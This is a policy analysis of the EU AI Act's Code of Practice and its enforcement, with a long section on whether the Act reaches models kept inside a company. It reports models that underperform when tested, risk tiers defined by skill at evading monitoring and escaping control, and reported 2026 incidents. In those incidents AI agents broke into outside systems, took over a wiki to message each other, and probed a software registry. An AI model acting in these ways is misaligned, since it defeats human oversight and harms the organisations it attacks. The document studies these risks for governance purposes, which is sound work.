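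A model that recognises it is being tested may deliberately underperform, so a reassuring result may be misleading. Under the chapter, companies are to minimise this risk with techniques that are at least "state of the art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. That standard rises as research improves, but the best available technique may still fail. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

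### What counts as too dangerous, and who decides

The company then compares its findings with limits it has set itself. For each of the four named risks, the Code requires measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. The company must explain why staying within its limits keeps the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin in case tests are wrong or safeguards fail.

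Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, a condition that Article 55 lacks. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Because the measure covers development as well as release, a company that judged the risk of further training unacceptable would have to stop training until it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

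OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the framework it wrote for the Code and for California's law, shows what this looks like in practice. It has three tiers for loss of control, each combining a level of skill with a level of evasion:

| Tier | Skill | Ability to evade control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
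| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained work | Reliably evades detection by a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

These tiers are hard to apply. A model might match an expert programmer and still be poor at evading detection, and the table does not show which tier it would belong to. OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory" except where they concern AI self-improvement. It does take the sensible precaution of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule that out.

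The third tier comes close to the usual definition of superintelligence, but OpenAI does not treat reaching it as unacceptable in itself. Instead, OpenAI judges from the evidence as a whole whether the risk remaining after safeguards is within "acceptable levels". For a model at the third tier, much of that evidence would be unreliable, because monitoring could no longer show whether the model was under control. A limit meant to stop such a model would have to apply earlier, while the tests still work.

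OpenAI's leaders have the final word on whether its models are controllable enough to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership can override them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, urges OpenAI to remove that power. The Code gives the AI Office no vote on the release, although the Office can dispute the decision afterwards under the Act.

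The same document seems to fall short of the Code on manipulation. The Code lets companies use criteria other than tiers for some risks, but it requires tiers for four named risks, including manipulation. OpenAI publishes no tiers for manipulation and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it. It argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing a model beforehand, which may be right, since an influence campaign depends on what thousands of accounts do together. The unredacted version in Brussels may contain the missing tiers.

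### Safeguards and security

The Code lets companies choose their safeguards, but these must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Its examples include filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse requests, and releasing it first to vetted users. The example most directly relevant to loss of control, which the chapter classes as an emerging technique, is protection against a model's ability to undermine its other safeguards.

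*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of twelve developers and found that they offered little against loss of control. Most described open research directions instead of working measures. The Code can require adequate safeguards, but if nobody knows how to build them, a company can comply only by holding the model back.

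The security requirements are more concrete. Signatories must protect model weights against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also protect against any other attackers they expect, which for the leading companies surely includes foreign states. The chapter counts the model itself as a possible insider, so companies must isolate it in closed test environments and guard against it copying its own weights.

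A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Mistral could probably claim the exemption for Mistral Large 4, which scored below two downloadable Chinese models on the October index.

### The model report

Before releasing a model, the company prepares a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the company finds the risks acceptable, under what conditions they would no longer be acceptable, and how it made the decision. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation so that officials can examine the model's behaviour themselves. The company also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and states whether it uses the model to build or oversee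 other models.

For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report every six months. It must update it sooner if its justification no longer holds, for instance after a near miss.

The AI Office may receive all this as late as the day of release. If the company is acting in good faith and sends a shorter interim report, the full one can follow up to 15 business days later. The company does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. It sends the office unredacted reports, except where national security laws that bind it require redactions. For most signatories at the frontier these are American laws, so the US government could prevent the office from reading about the capabilities that most concern the EU.

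Members of the public may see much less. Companies publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

### Outside evaluators

Qualified evaluators independent of the company must also test the model, with two exceptions. The text only partly supports critics' view that these are loopholes.

The first exception is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on the relevant benchmarks, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. A developer could hardly use this exception for a model that advances the frontier as a whole, but it could use it for individual risks. If a new model is much better at hacking but no better at biology, only its hacking skills would need outside testing. A company relying on a weak benchmark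 might then miss an improvement that an outside tester would have noticed.

The second exception causes more difficulty. A company may proceed without qualified evaluators if it searches early and fails to find any. A public call open for 20 business days counts as a search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can competently test whether a model would resist human control, so the exception may apply most readily to this risk, where an independent opinion is most valuable.

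After releasing a model, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version. This access must include the model's reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These rights help catch mistakes, but only after the model is in use.

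### Responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 covers who inside the company manages these risks, and divides the work into four jobs. A committee of the board, or an independent body, oversees risk management. Executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates. Another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, supports and monitors their risk management. An internal auditor or similar official, with outside help where appropriate, checks whether the risk management system works. A company that adopts this arrangement normally satisfies the measure, though it may choose another.

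Under this arrangement, the head of research cannot be the only person judging whether a new model is controllable. But the Code does not give the monitoring executive or the auditor a veto. Google has signed the Code, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret the commitment. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities because companies most need clarification there. It interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and considers the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (that a rule should have practical effect). It also compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it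 derives priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for dividing responsibilities.

The checklist could prove useful because an official can establish fairly easily whether a company has a risk executive and whether that person also runs product development, whereas experts disagree about how to measure deception in a model. The study came out more than fifteen months after the Code and almost three months after enforcement began, so companies had to design their structures without it.

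### Incident reports

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines for doing so. Each deadline runs from when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model contributed to the incident, directly or indirectly.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
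| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The company keeps the records for at least five years.

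The Code sets no separate reporting deadline for loss of control. If a model copies its weights to an outside server, the five-day deadline applies. If it deceives its overseers for a week and staff catch it before any harm occurs, the episode is a near miss, which may require an updated model report but has no incident deadline. California requires developers to report some deception of this kind even when nobody is hurt. The gap in the Code is significant because near misses are the best available warning of a loss of control, and a developer may be unable to correct the real event afterwards.

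### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories to the Code, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. It had listed 28 in April. Since then, eight small organisations had disappeared from the list and one had joined, but no leading developer had left.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright rules an overreach in July 2025 and described other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

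Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in the same month that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about its scope, since Article 55 mentions neither a separate risk executive nor a 20-day search for outside evaluators. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because Meta still has to comply with Article 55 and, without the Code, has less guidance on what the AI Office will accept.

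DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have given no reasons, because according to the Future of Life Institute they have taken no public position at all.

Whether a company signed the Code is a poor guide to its conduct. The institute's panel gave Meta, which did not sign, a C- for its safety framework. Mistral signed but received an F because it had not published a framework by early June. The institute campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, and its panel grades severely, but whether a company has published a framework is a matter of fact. Not publishing one does not prove that Mistral broke the Code, because the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and a company can send its framework to the AI Office without publishing it.

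### How much the Code adds

Some critics say that the Code largely records what laboratories were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* gives this some support. For each safety measure in the third draft, it collects relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies. OpenAI also describes its framework for the Code as applying parts of its older Preparedness Framework to legal obligations.

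But a company can write a relevant passage without meeting the requirement, and the mapping study does not measure compliance. During the drafting, one industry submission objected that the planned access for outside evaluators went far beyond existing norms, which suggests that the Code was not just recording existing practice. The twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues scored were also weak on several points that the final Code covers. Most scored close to zero on searching for unknown risks. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the companies gave internal auditors no role.

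The policies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. The study adapted its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not from the Code, so a low score does not show that a company breached the Code. But the absence of risk executives and auditors suggests that the Code would have been weaker if it had only copied current practice.

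Even where the Code repeats an old promise, it makes the promise harder to abandon quietly. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous thresholds, and that some now make a pause depend on their competitors. Measure 4.2 of the Code has no exception for competition, so a signatory has to hold back a model that fails the company's own test, whatever its rivals do.

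A company can, however, change its own test for whether a risk is acceptable. The Code does not set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, and the companies' own limits are often vague. All twelve developers in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". A company could release a borderline model by redefining "acceptable" and recording the change in its changelog.

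Siméon Campos of SaferAI, which produced those low scores, still praises the Code in his talk *The EU Code of Practice* as comprehensive and focused on outcomes, which leaves companies room to find better methods. That is a good reason not to prescribe every test, since a test written into the Code in July 2025 would probably be out of date by now. It is a weaker reason to let each company decide how much danger the public should accept. Aviation regulators do not let manufacturers set their own acceptable crash rate, even though they let them choose how to build a safe aircraft.

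The AI Office could reject a limit that is too lax, because following the Code does not prove compliance with Article 55. But it would need its own evidence to do so, and nearly all the evidence now comes from the companies. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, criticises this reliance on companies' evidence for the most demanding duties. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about their computing power and test results.

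## Whether the Act reaches a superintelligent system kept in-house

The Code applies only to models that the AI Act already covers, and the Act is clearest about models on sale in Europe. A developer may keep its most capable model in-house for months before selling it, or may never release it. Pistillo (2025), of the evaluation firm Apollo Research, notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

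In a hypothetical case, an American company automates most of its research with AI and trains a superintelligent system. Only the company's staff use this "internal model", mainly to develop further models, and it runs on servers in the United States. The company has signed the Code and sells a weaker model in the EU. This "European model" carries systemic risk under the Act.

No company has announced a superintelligent system kept in-house, but OpenAI has said that it wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) asks whether the Act reaches in-house models, because an OpenAI model meant only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in July's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

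### Training

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model goes on the market or a system goes into service. The company therefore needs no permission to start the training run, and the AI Office cannot stop it.

The Commission's guidelines complicate this. As quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site, they start a model's life cycle at "the start of the large pre-training run", the long first phase in which a model learns from general data. Once a model qualifies as general-purpose, the duties covering its whole life cycle apply from that moment, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The guidelines are compatible with Article 2(8) if the duties depend on whether the company eventually sells the model. If it does, it should have been assessing the model's risks since pre-training began, and if it never does,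 it was doing exempt research all along. But an official who asks questions during the run cannot tell whether the company will sell the model, and the company may not have decided.

The duty to notify the Commission has the same weakness. Article 52 places this duty on the "provider", which Article 3 defines as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The company must notify the Commission about the European model, but it could stay silent about the internal one as long as it has no plans to release it. The Commission could try to designate the internal model on its own initiative, perhaps after an alert from the scientific panel, but a designation changes a model's risk class and does not place it on the market.

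### Use inside the company

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either to a customer or "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing them on the market. A lawyer for a company that keeps its model in-house would argue from this omission that the Act does not cover the model, and would add that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page also describes research, development and prototyping before release as outside the Act.

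Pistillo responds by distinguishing a model from a system. To run experiments, a model needs access to code, computing power and tools, and a model with these attached is a system. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The Act would then apply to an internal model from the day the company starts using it. Kwon and Casper accept this argument in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) and think it would cover most general-purpose models that companies use in their own operations.

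The recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exception only in a footnote, but the company would surely cite it first. It would probably not help, because the recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", and the European Commission's 2024 Q&A makes the absence of systemic risk a condition of the exception. The internal model also helps to build the model that the company sells in Europe, so the company would struggle to call it inessential.

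A better objection is that a recital, such as recital 97, cannot override an article. Pistillo relies on this rule himself when he rejects a broad research exemption suggested by recital 109. The company could use the same rule against him, because Article 2 does not mention putting models into service and recital 97 appears to add it. His best reply is that the recital only explains what "placing on the market" means. He also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would be strange, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker, specialised systems but not its most capable ones.

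He is less sure of a broader argument that any business use of a model counts as placing it on the market. The Commission's guidelines give this some support, since their examples of placing on the market include use for internal processes, according to the law firm Freshfields. But if every business use counted, placing a system on the market would differ little from putting it into service, and the legislators presumably used two terms for a reason.

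The company could next invoke Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act doesn't define scientific research, but recital 25 distinguishes it from product-oriented research and keeps any other system used for research within the Act. Pistillo draws the boundary using REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and it puts improving a product or production process in a separate category. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a system that speeds up the training of the next commercial model.

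The analogy is imperfect because some scientific projects are very large, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Even under a broad definition of science, the company would have to show that it built the internal model for science alone, when it actually built the model to make better products.

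Geography is a more serious obstacle to applying the Act. The definition of putting into service requires use "in the Union", and Pistillo leaves open how courts will interpret those words. If engineers in a Dublin office use the internal model, the argument from recital 97 works. If only staff in the United States use it, the most promising provision is Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign companies when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Pistillo gives the example of a company that sends research results from an internal system to its European staff.

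That provision would achieve little because it concerns systems, while the duties that matter for a superintelligent system are in Article 55 and fall on providers of models. The Act also does not class automating AI research as a high-risk use of a system.

The text better supports the view that the Act covers internal use within Europe, since Recital 97 addresses almost exactly this situation and the research exclusions are narrow. The wording favours the view that the Act does not reach a system the company uses entirely within the United States, unless something connects the model to the European market.

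### Limited release

Suppose the company now gives a few partners access to the internal model. If even one of them is a European bank, Articles 53 and 55 would probably apply, because a model can be placed on the market without payment or a public launch. According to Freshfields, the Commission's examples include access through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) and a copy on a customer's own infrastructure. The AI Office could then demand the technical documentation and, because the company signed the Code, a full Model Report.

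It is much less clear whether the Act applies if every partner is American. Anthropic's release of Mythos, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, raised this problem in 2026. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that EU institutions had no access, despite four or five meetings with the company. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, finds it unclear whether a model blocked in Europe would come under the Act if somebody used it to hack European systems. It suggests that Anthropic could rely on the Act's exclusion for research before release. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks the Mythos programme probably did not count as such testing. The hypothetical company would find it harder to rely on the exclusion if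 its partners used the internal model for their daily work.

Even when the Act applies, limited releases can also go without proper testing. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers focus their evaluations on standard releases and cover trusted-access programmes, which are for selected users, less consistently. It recommends evaluating the biological risks of these programmes too.

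If one of the partners is the American military, the company might invoke the national-security exclusion, which exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A separate system for the Pentagon would be exempt, but the system the company uses for commercial research would not become exempt because the military also used it.

### Sale in Europe

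The AI Office's best chance of finding out about the internal model is through the weaker one the company sells in the EU. Articles 53 and 55 apply in full to the weaker model because it is sold there. Martino Lena (2026) lists the office's main powers in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*: it can demand documentation under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. How far these powers extend to the internal model depends on how the company made the weaker one.

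The company might have taken the internal model, trained it to refuse dangerous requests, restricted its tools and sold the result in Europe. Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm, reads the guidelines as treating everything the original provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life cycle. On this reading, the internal and European models would be versions of one model, and the company would have to assess the risks of both. The Code requires the Model Report to describe the versions a company uses as well as those it sells, including how their risks and safeguards differ. The AI Office would therefore learn that the internal version exists and roughly how dangerous the company thinks it is.

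Alternatively, the company could train the European model from scratch on text written by the internal one. The two would then be separate models, and the report on the European model would not have to cover the internal one in the same detail. The AI Office could still find traces of the internal model, because a provider must document where its training data came from, and the compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the European model's total. If the data came from an undisclosed system, an official could ask about that system under Article 91. The company would have to answer questions to the extent that they concerned the European model's compliance, and could contest the rest.

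The Commission could also cite its General FAQ, which applies the duties to models used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties. A model that writes another model's training data fits this description well. But the FAQ and the guidelines are not binding, and a court would still have to find that a process in California amounts to placing a model on the European market.

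| Facts of the case | Does the Act cover the internal model? |
|---|---|
| Both models come from the same pre-training run | Probably yes, as versions of one model |
| Separate models, but staff in the EU use the internal one | Probably yes, through recital 97 |
| Separate models, internal one used only in the US but essential to the European product | Yes on the Commission's interpretation, doubtful on the Act's wording |
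| Separate models, internal one used only in the US and not needed for any European product | Probably no |

A company that wanted to hide its best system from the AI Office could therefore improve its chances by paying for a separate training run and keeping its European staff away from it.

### What the Act can do about extreme capability

If a court decides all these questions in the AI Office's favour, the company's duties under Article 55 and the Code cover the internal model, including the duty to stop using it if the company finds the risk unacceptable. The Commission can evaluate a model before release, as Stan reports, and can demand safeguards if it finds a serious systemic risk. Its last resort is to restrict sales of the model or order its withdrawal from the market.

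That sanction is strong against a product but weak against a system that is valuable mainly for what it does inside the company. Withdrawing the internal model from the European market would not oblige the company to switch it off in California. The AI Office has no licence to revoke and no limit on capability or compute to enforce. The company could also leave the European market altogether, and the owner of a superintelligent system might consider the lost European revenue minor.

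The AI Office also has to know that the system exists. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to establish jurisdiction, but need jurisdiction to compel companies to provide that information. When a product is on sale, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. An internal system gets no such attention unless it causes an incident or an employee discloses it.

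Kwon and Casper write that, for an internal-only model, the AI Office would receive mainly the company's general safety framework and any incident reports, because the detailed Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of recital 97, under which internal use normally counts as placing on the market. If that reading is right, the company owes a Model Report for the internal model too.

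Even a full report could soon be out of date. Under the Code, the company itself decides whether a change, such as new tools or more computing power, is material enough to require an update. An internal system retrained every week could become far more capable through steps that each seemed minor. The AI Office is at least following the subject. According to Uuk, the review of technical developments it presented to the Act's advisory forum in November included the automation of AI research.

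### Proposals to close the gaps

Martino Lena makes the least demanding proposal. She points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose that these are decisions. She wants a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would help the AI Office compare companies, but a company could still make reckless choices and describe them accurately.

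Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, and the AI Office has invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. On-site inspectors would address the secrecy problem directly. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data in real time. But those inspectors represent the country where the plant is located, whereas a European team would need the company's consent to enter a laboratory in San Francisco, and probably the American government's tolerance.

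The EU could also write independent evaluation into the Act and remove the exceptions that the Code allows. Companies would then no longer decide alone whether a powerful model was safe enough to use. One objection is that few evaluators are qualified. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence they need, and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Companies could also object that every outsider with access to an unreleased system is a security risk. For a superintelligent system that risk is serious and is a reason to vet evaluators thoroughly, but it doesn't justify leaving the developer as the only judge.

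Red lines would go further by prohibiting certain systems or capabilities. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. The Statement on Superintelligence, published the following month, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The EU could add a red line to the Act's list of banned practices, which it has already extended once, in the Digital Omnibus. But those bans apply to selling, putting into service or using AI systems, so a ban on superintelligence in the same form would not stop anyone from training a superintelligent system abroad.

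A ban would also need a definition that officials could apply before the system existed. Superintelligence is usually defined by what a system can do, so the company would learn whether its model met the definition only by training and testing it. Legislators could set the limit lower to leave a safety margin, or prohibit a particular step, such as letting AI develop its successors without human approval. The second rule wouldn't have stopped the company in the hypothetical case, because it approved its automated research.

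People who see AI as normal technology would object that such a ban addresses harms nobody has yet demonstrated. According to Uuk, the American government opposes international regulation because it thinks regulation holds back innovation, and Commissioner Virkkunen replies that good regulation builds the trust innovation depends on.

Legislators could instead require developers to show, before using a model and at intervals afterwards, that people can still correct it and shut it down. This would shift the burden of proof from the AI Office, which at present has to build a case against a model already in use. But nobody knows how to prove such control over a system more capable than its testers, particularly one that can recognise a test, so the requirement might amount to a moratorium on the most advanced systems. Supporters could reasonably answer that a company should not run such a system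 if it cannot show that it controls it.

Any of these rules could bind an American company only through its access to the European market. The EU could, for example, refuse to let a company sell any model in Europe unless its internal models met the same requirements. That would remove the advantage of a separate training run, but the company could still leave the European market.

### How far the Act treats AI as a product

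The Act applies and enforces its rules as if frontier AI were an ordinary product. A company's main duties begin when it places a model on the market. The company assesses its own model, and the strongest remedies are fines and removal from sale. This makes the Act poorly suited to risks that arise before a sale or without one.

In other respects, the Act goes well beyond ordinary product law. It classifies general-purpose models by capability, extends some duties back to the start of pre-training and lets a central office test models itself. Uuk regards this separate regime as a successful adaptation to ChatGPT. But the regime applies only if the company sells a model in Europe or does something the law treats as equivalent.

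## The first months of enforcement

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and the other was a powerful unreleased model. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude, also during testing, had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

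The disclosures came just before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. They also showed that part of the hypothetical case had happened, since a model that existed only inside one company had helped to break into another.

### What OpenAI had to report

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The full wording, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, does not mention the public or the victim.

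The Act's definition of a serious incident covers the same harms as the Code's reporting deadlines, but leaves out cybersecurity breaches. A break-in at a software platform therefore fits the definition poorly, although stolen data might count as harm to property and exposed personal data as a breach of rights. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because its five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

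A future incident could escape the reporting duty if it involved only an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market. OpenAI said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible for the break-in, but the duty probably applied because Sol, which was also involved, was a commercial product. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the incident to the AI Office.

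OpenAI notified the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's rapporteur for the Act, nevertheless complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. That complaint is accurate only if OpenAI published the post before notifying the office. Benifei also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. But even with prompt notification, the Commission would have been relying on the company whose models caused the damage. Hugging Face found the breach itself and, as the victim, had no duty under Article 55 to report it to the EU.

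Two other OpenAI incidents, both from the spring, are more awkward for the company. In one, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew weeks before they said anything. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but refused to say when. But Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The Commission's statement is better evidence because it came from a named spokesperson, but without a filing date, outsiders cannot judge whether the delay was "undue".

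In the other incident, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent researchers made this public on 11 September. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit.

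Euractiv suggests that OpenAI interprets "serious" narrowly. That interpretation is defensible if OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, because the Act does not specify how much harm an incident must cause to count as serious. Without that threshold, the company under suspicion decides whether the regulator receives a report. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, and filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious company would lose little by reporting doubtful cases.

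### The powers since August

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to bridge this gap with "qualified alerts", formal warnings about a model from the scientific panel. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026, ten months into the twelve-month gap.

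Since 2 August, the Commission has had four main powers, which it exercises largely through the AI Office. Cornelißen (2026) lists them by article in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do so |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
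| 93 | Require a provider to comply or reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary; an order to reduce risks must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Impose fines | When a provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently |

To evaluate a model under Article 92, the Commission can ask for access through an API or to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. Article 93 lets it order a recall without an evaluation, but it would need strong evidence to defend the recall in court. Before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments. It can make these binding and close the matter, so a company that cooperates can settle without losing access to the market.

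The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the calculation is:

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, about eleven days' revenue, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. That would hurt, but a company that expected a large commercial advantage from releasing a model early might still accept the risk. Withdrawal from the market would cost it more if Europe were an important source of revenue.

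The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model, or for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request. Stan notes that refusing a request is alone enough for a fine. In practice, if a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. EU competition law works in a similar way, with a "simple request" first and a binding decision later.

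The July break-in happened before the Commission had any of these powers, so OpenAI could argue that it cannot be fined for what it did then. The Commission could reply that Article 55 was already binding, but its case would be stronger if it relied on failures that continued after 2 August, such as poor isolation of models under test or a report that OpenAI still had not filed.

### The first requests

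Mätzler dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". Some accounts give 1 September, which was the day the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the small Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

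The requests had two subjects. On safety, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, including how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

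The other subject was copyright. Euractiv reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It had chosen companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Cornelißen writes that "more than 30" providers received requests about safety, copyright, or both. If both figures are right, nearly every recipient had to answer questions about copyright, and only some about safety.

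The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, and that others had not because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. A spokesperson later said the letters had gone mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. In September, the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

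The two companies with known incidents may therefore have received no formal request in the first round. There was a practical case for leaving them out, since they were already supplying documents and an informal exchange can be quicker. But leaving them out would also have weakened the AI Office's position, because the fines for misleading answers apply to formal requests.

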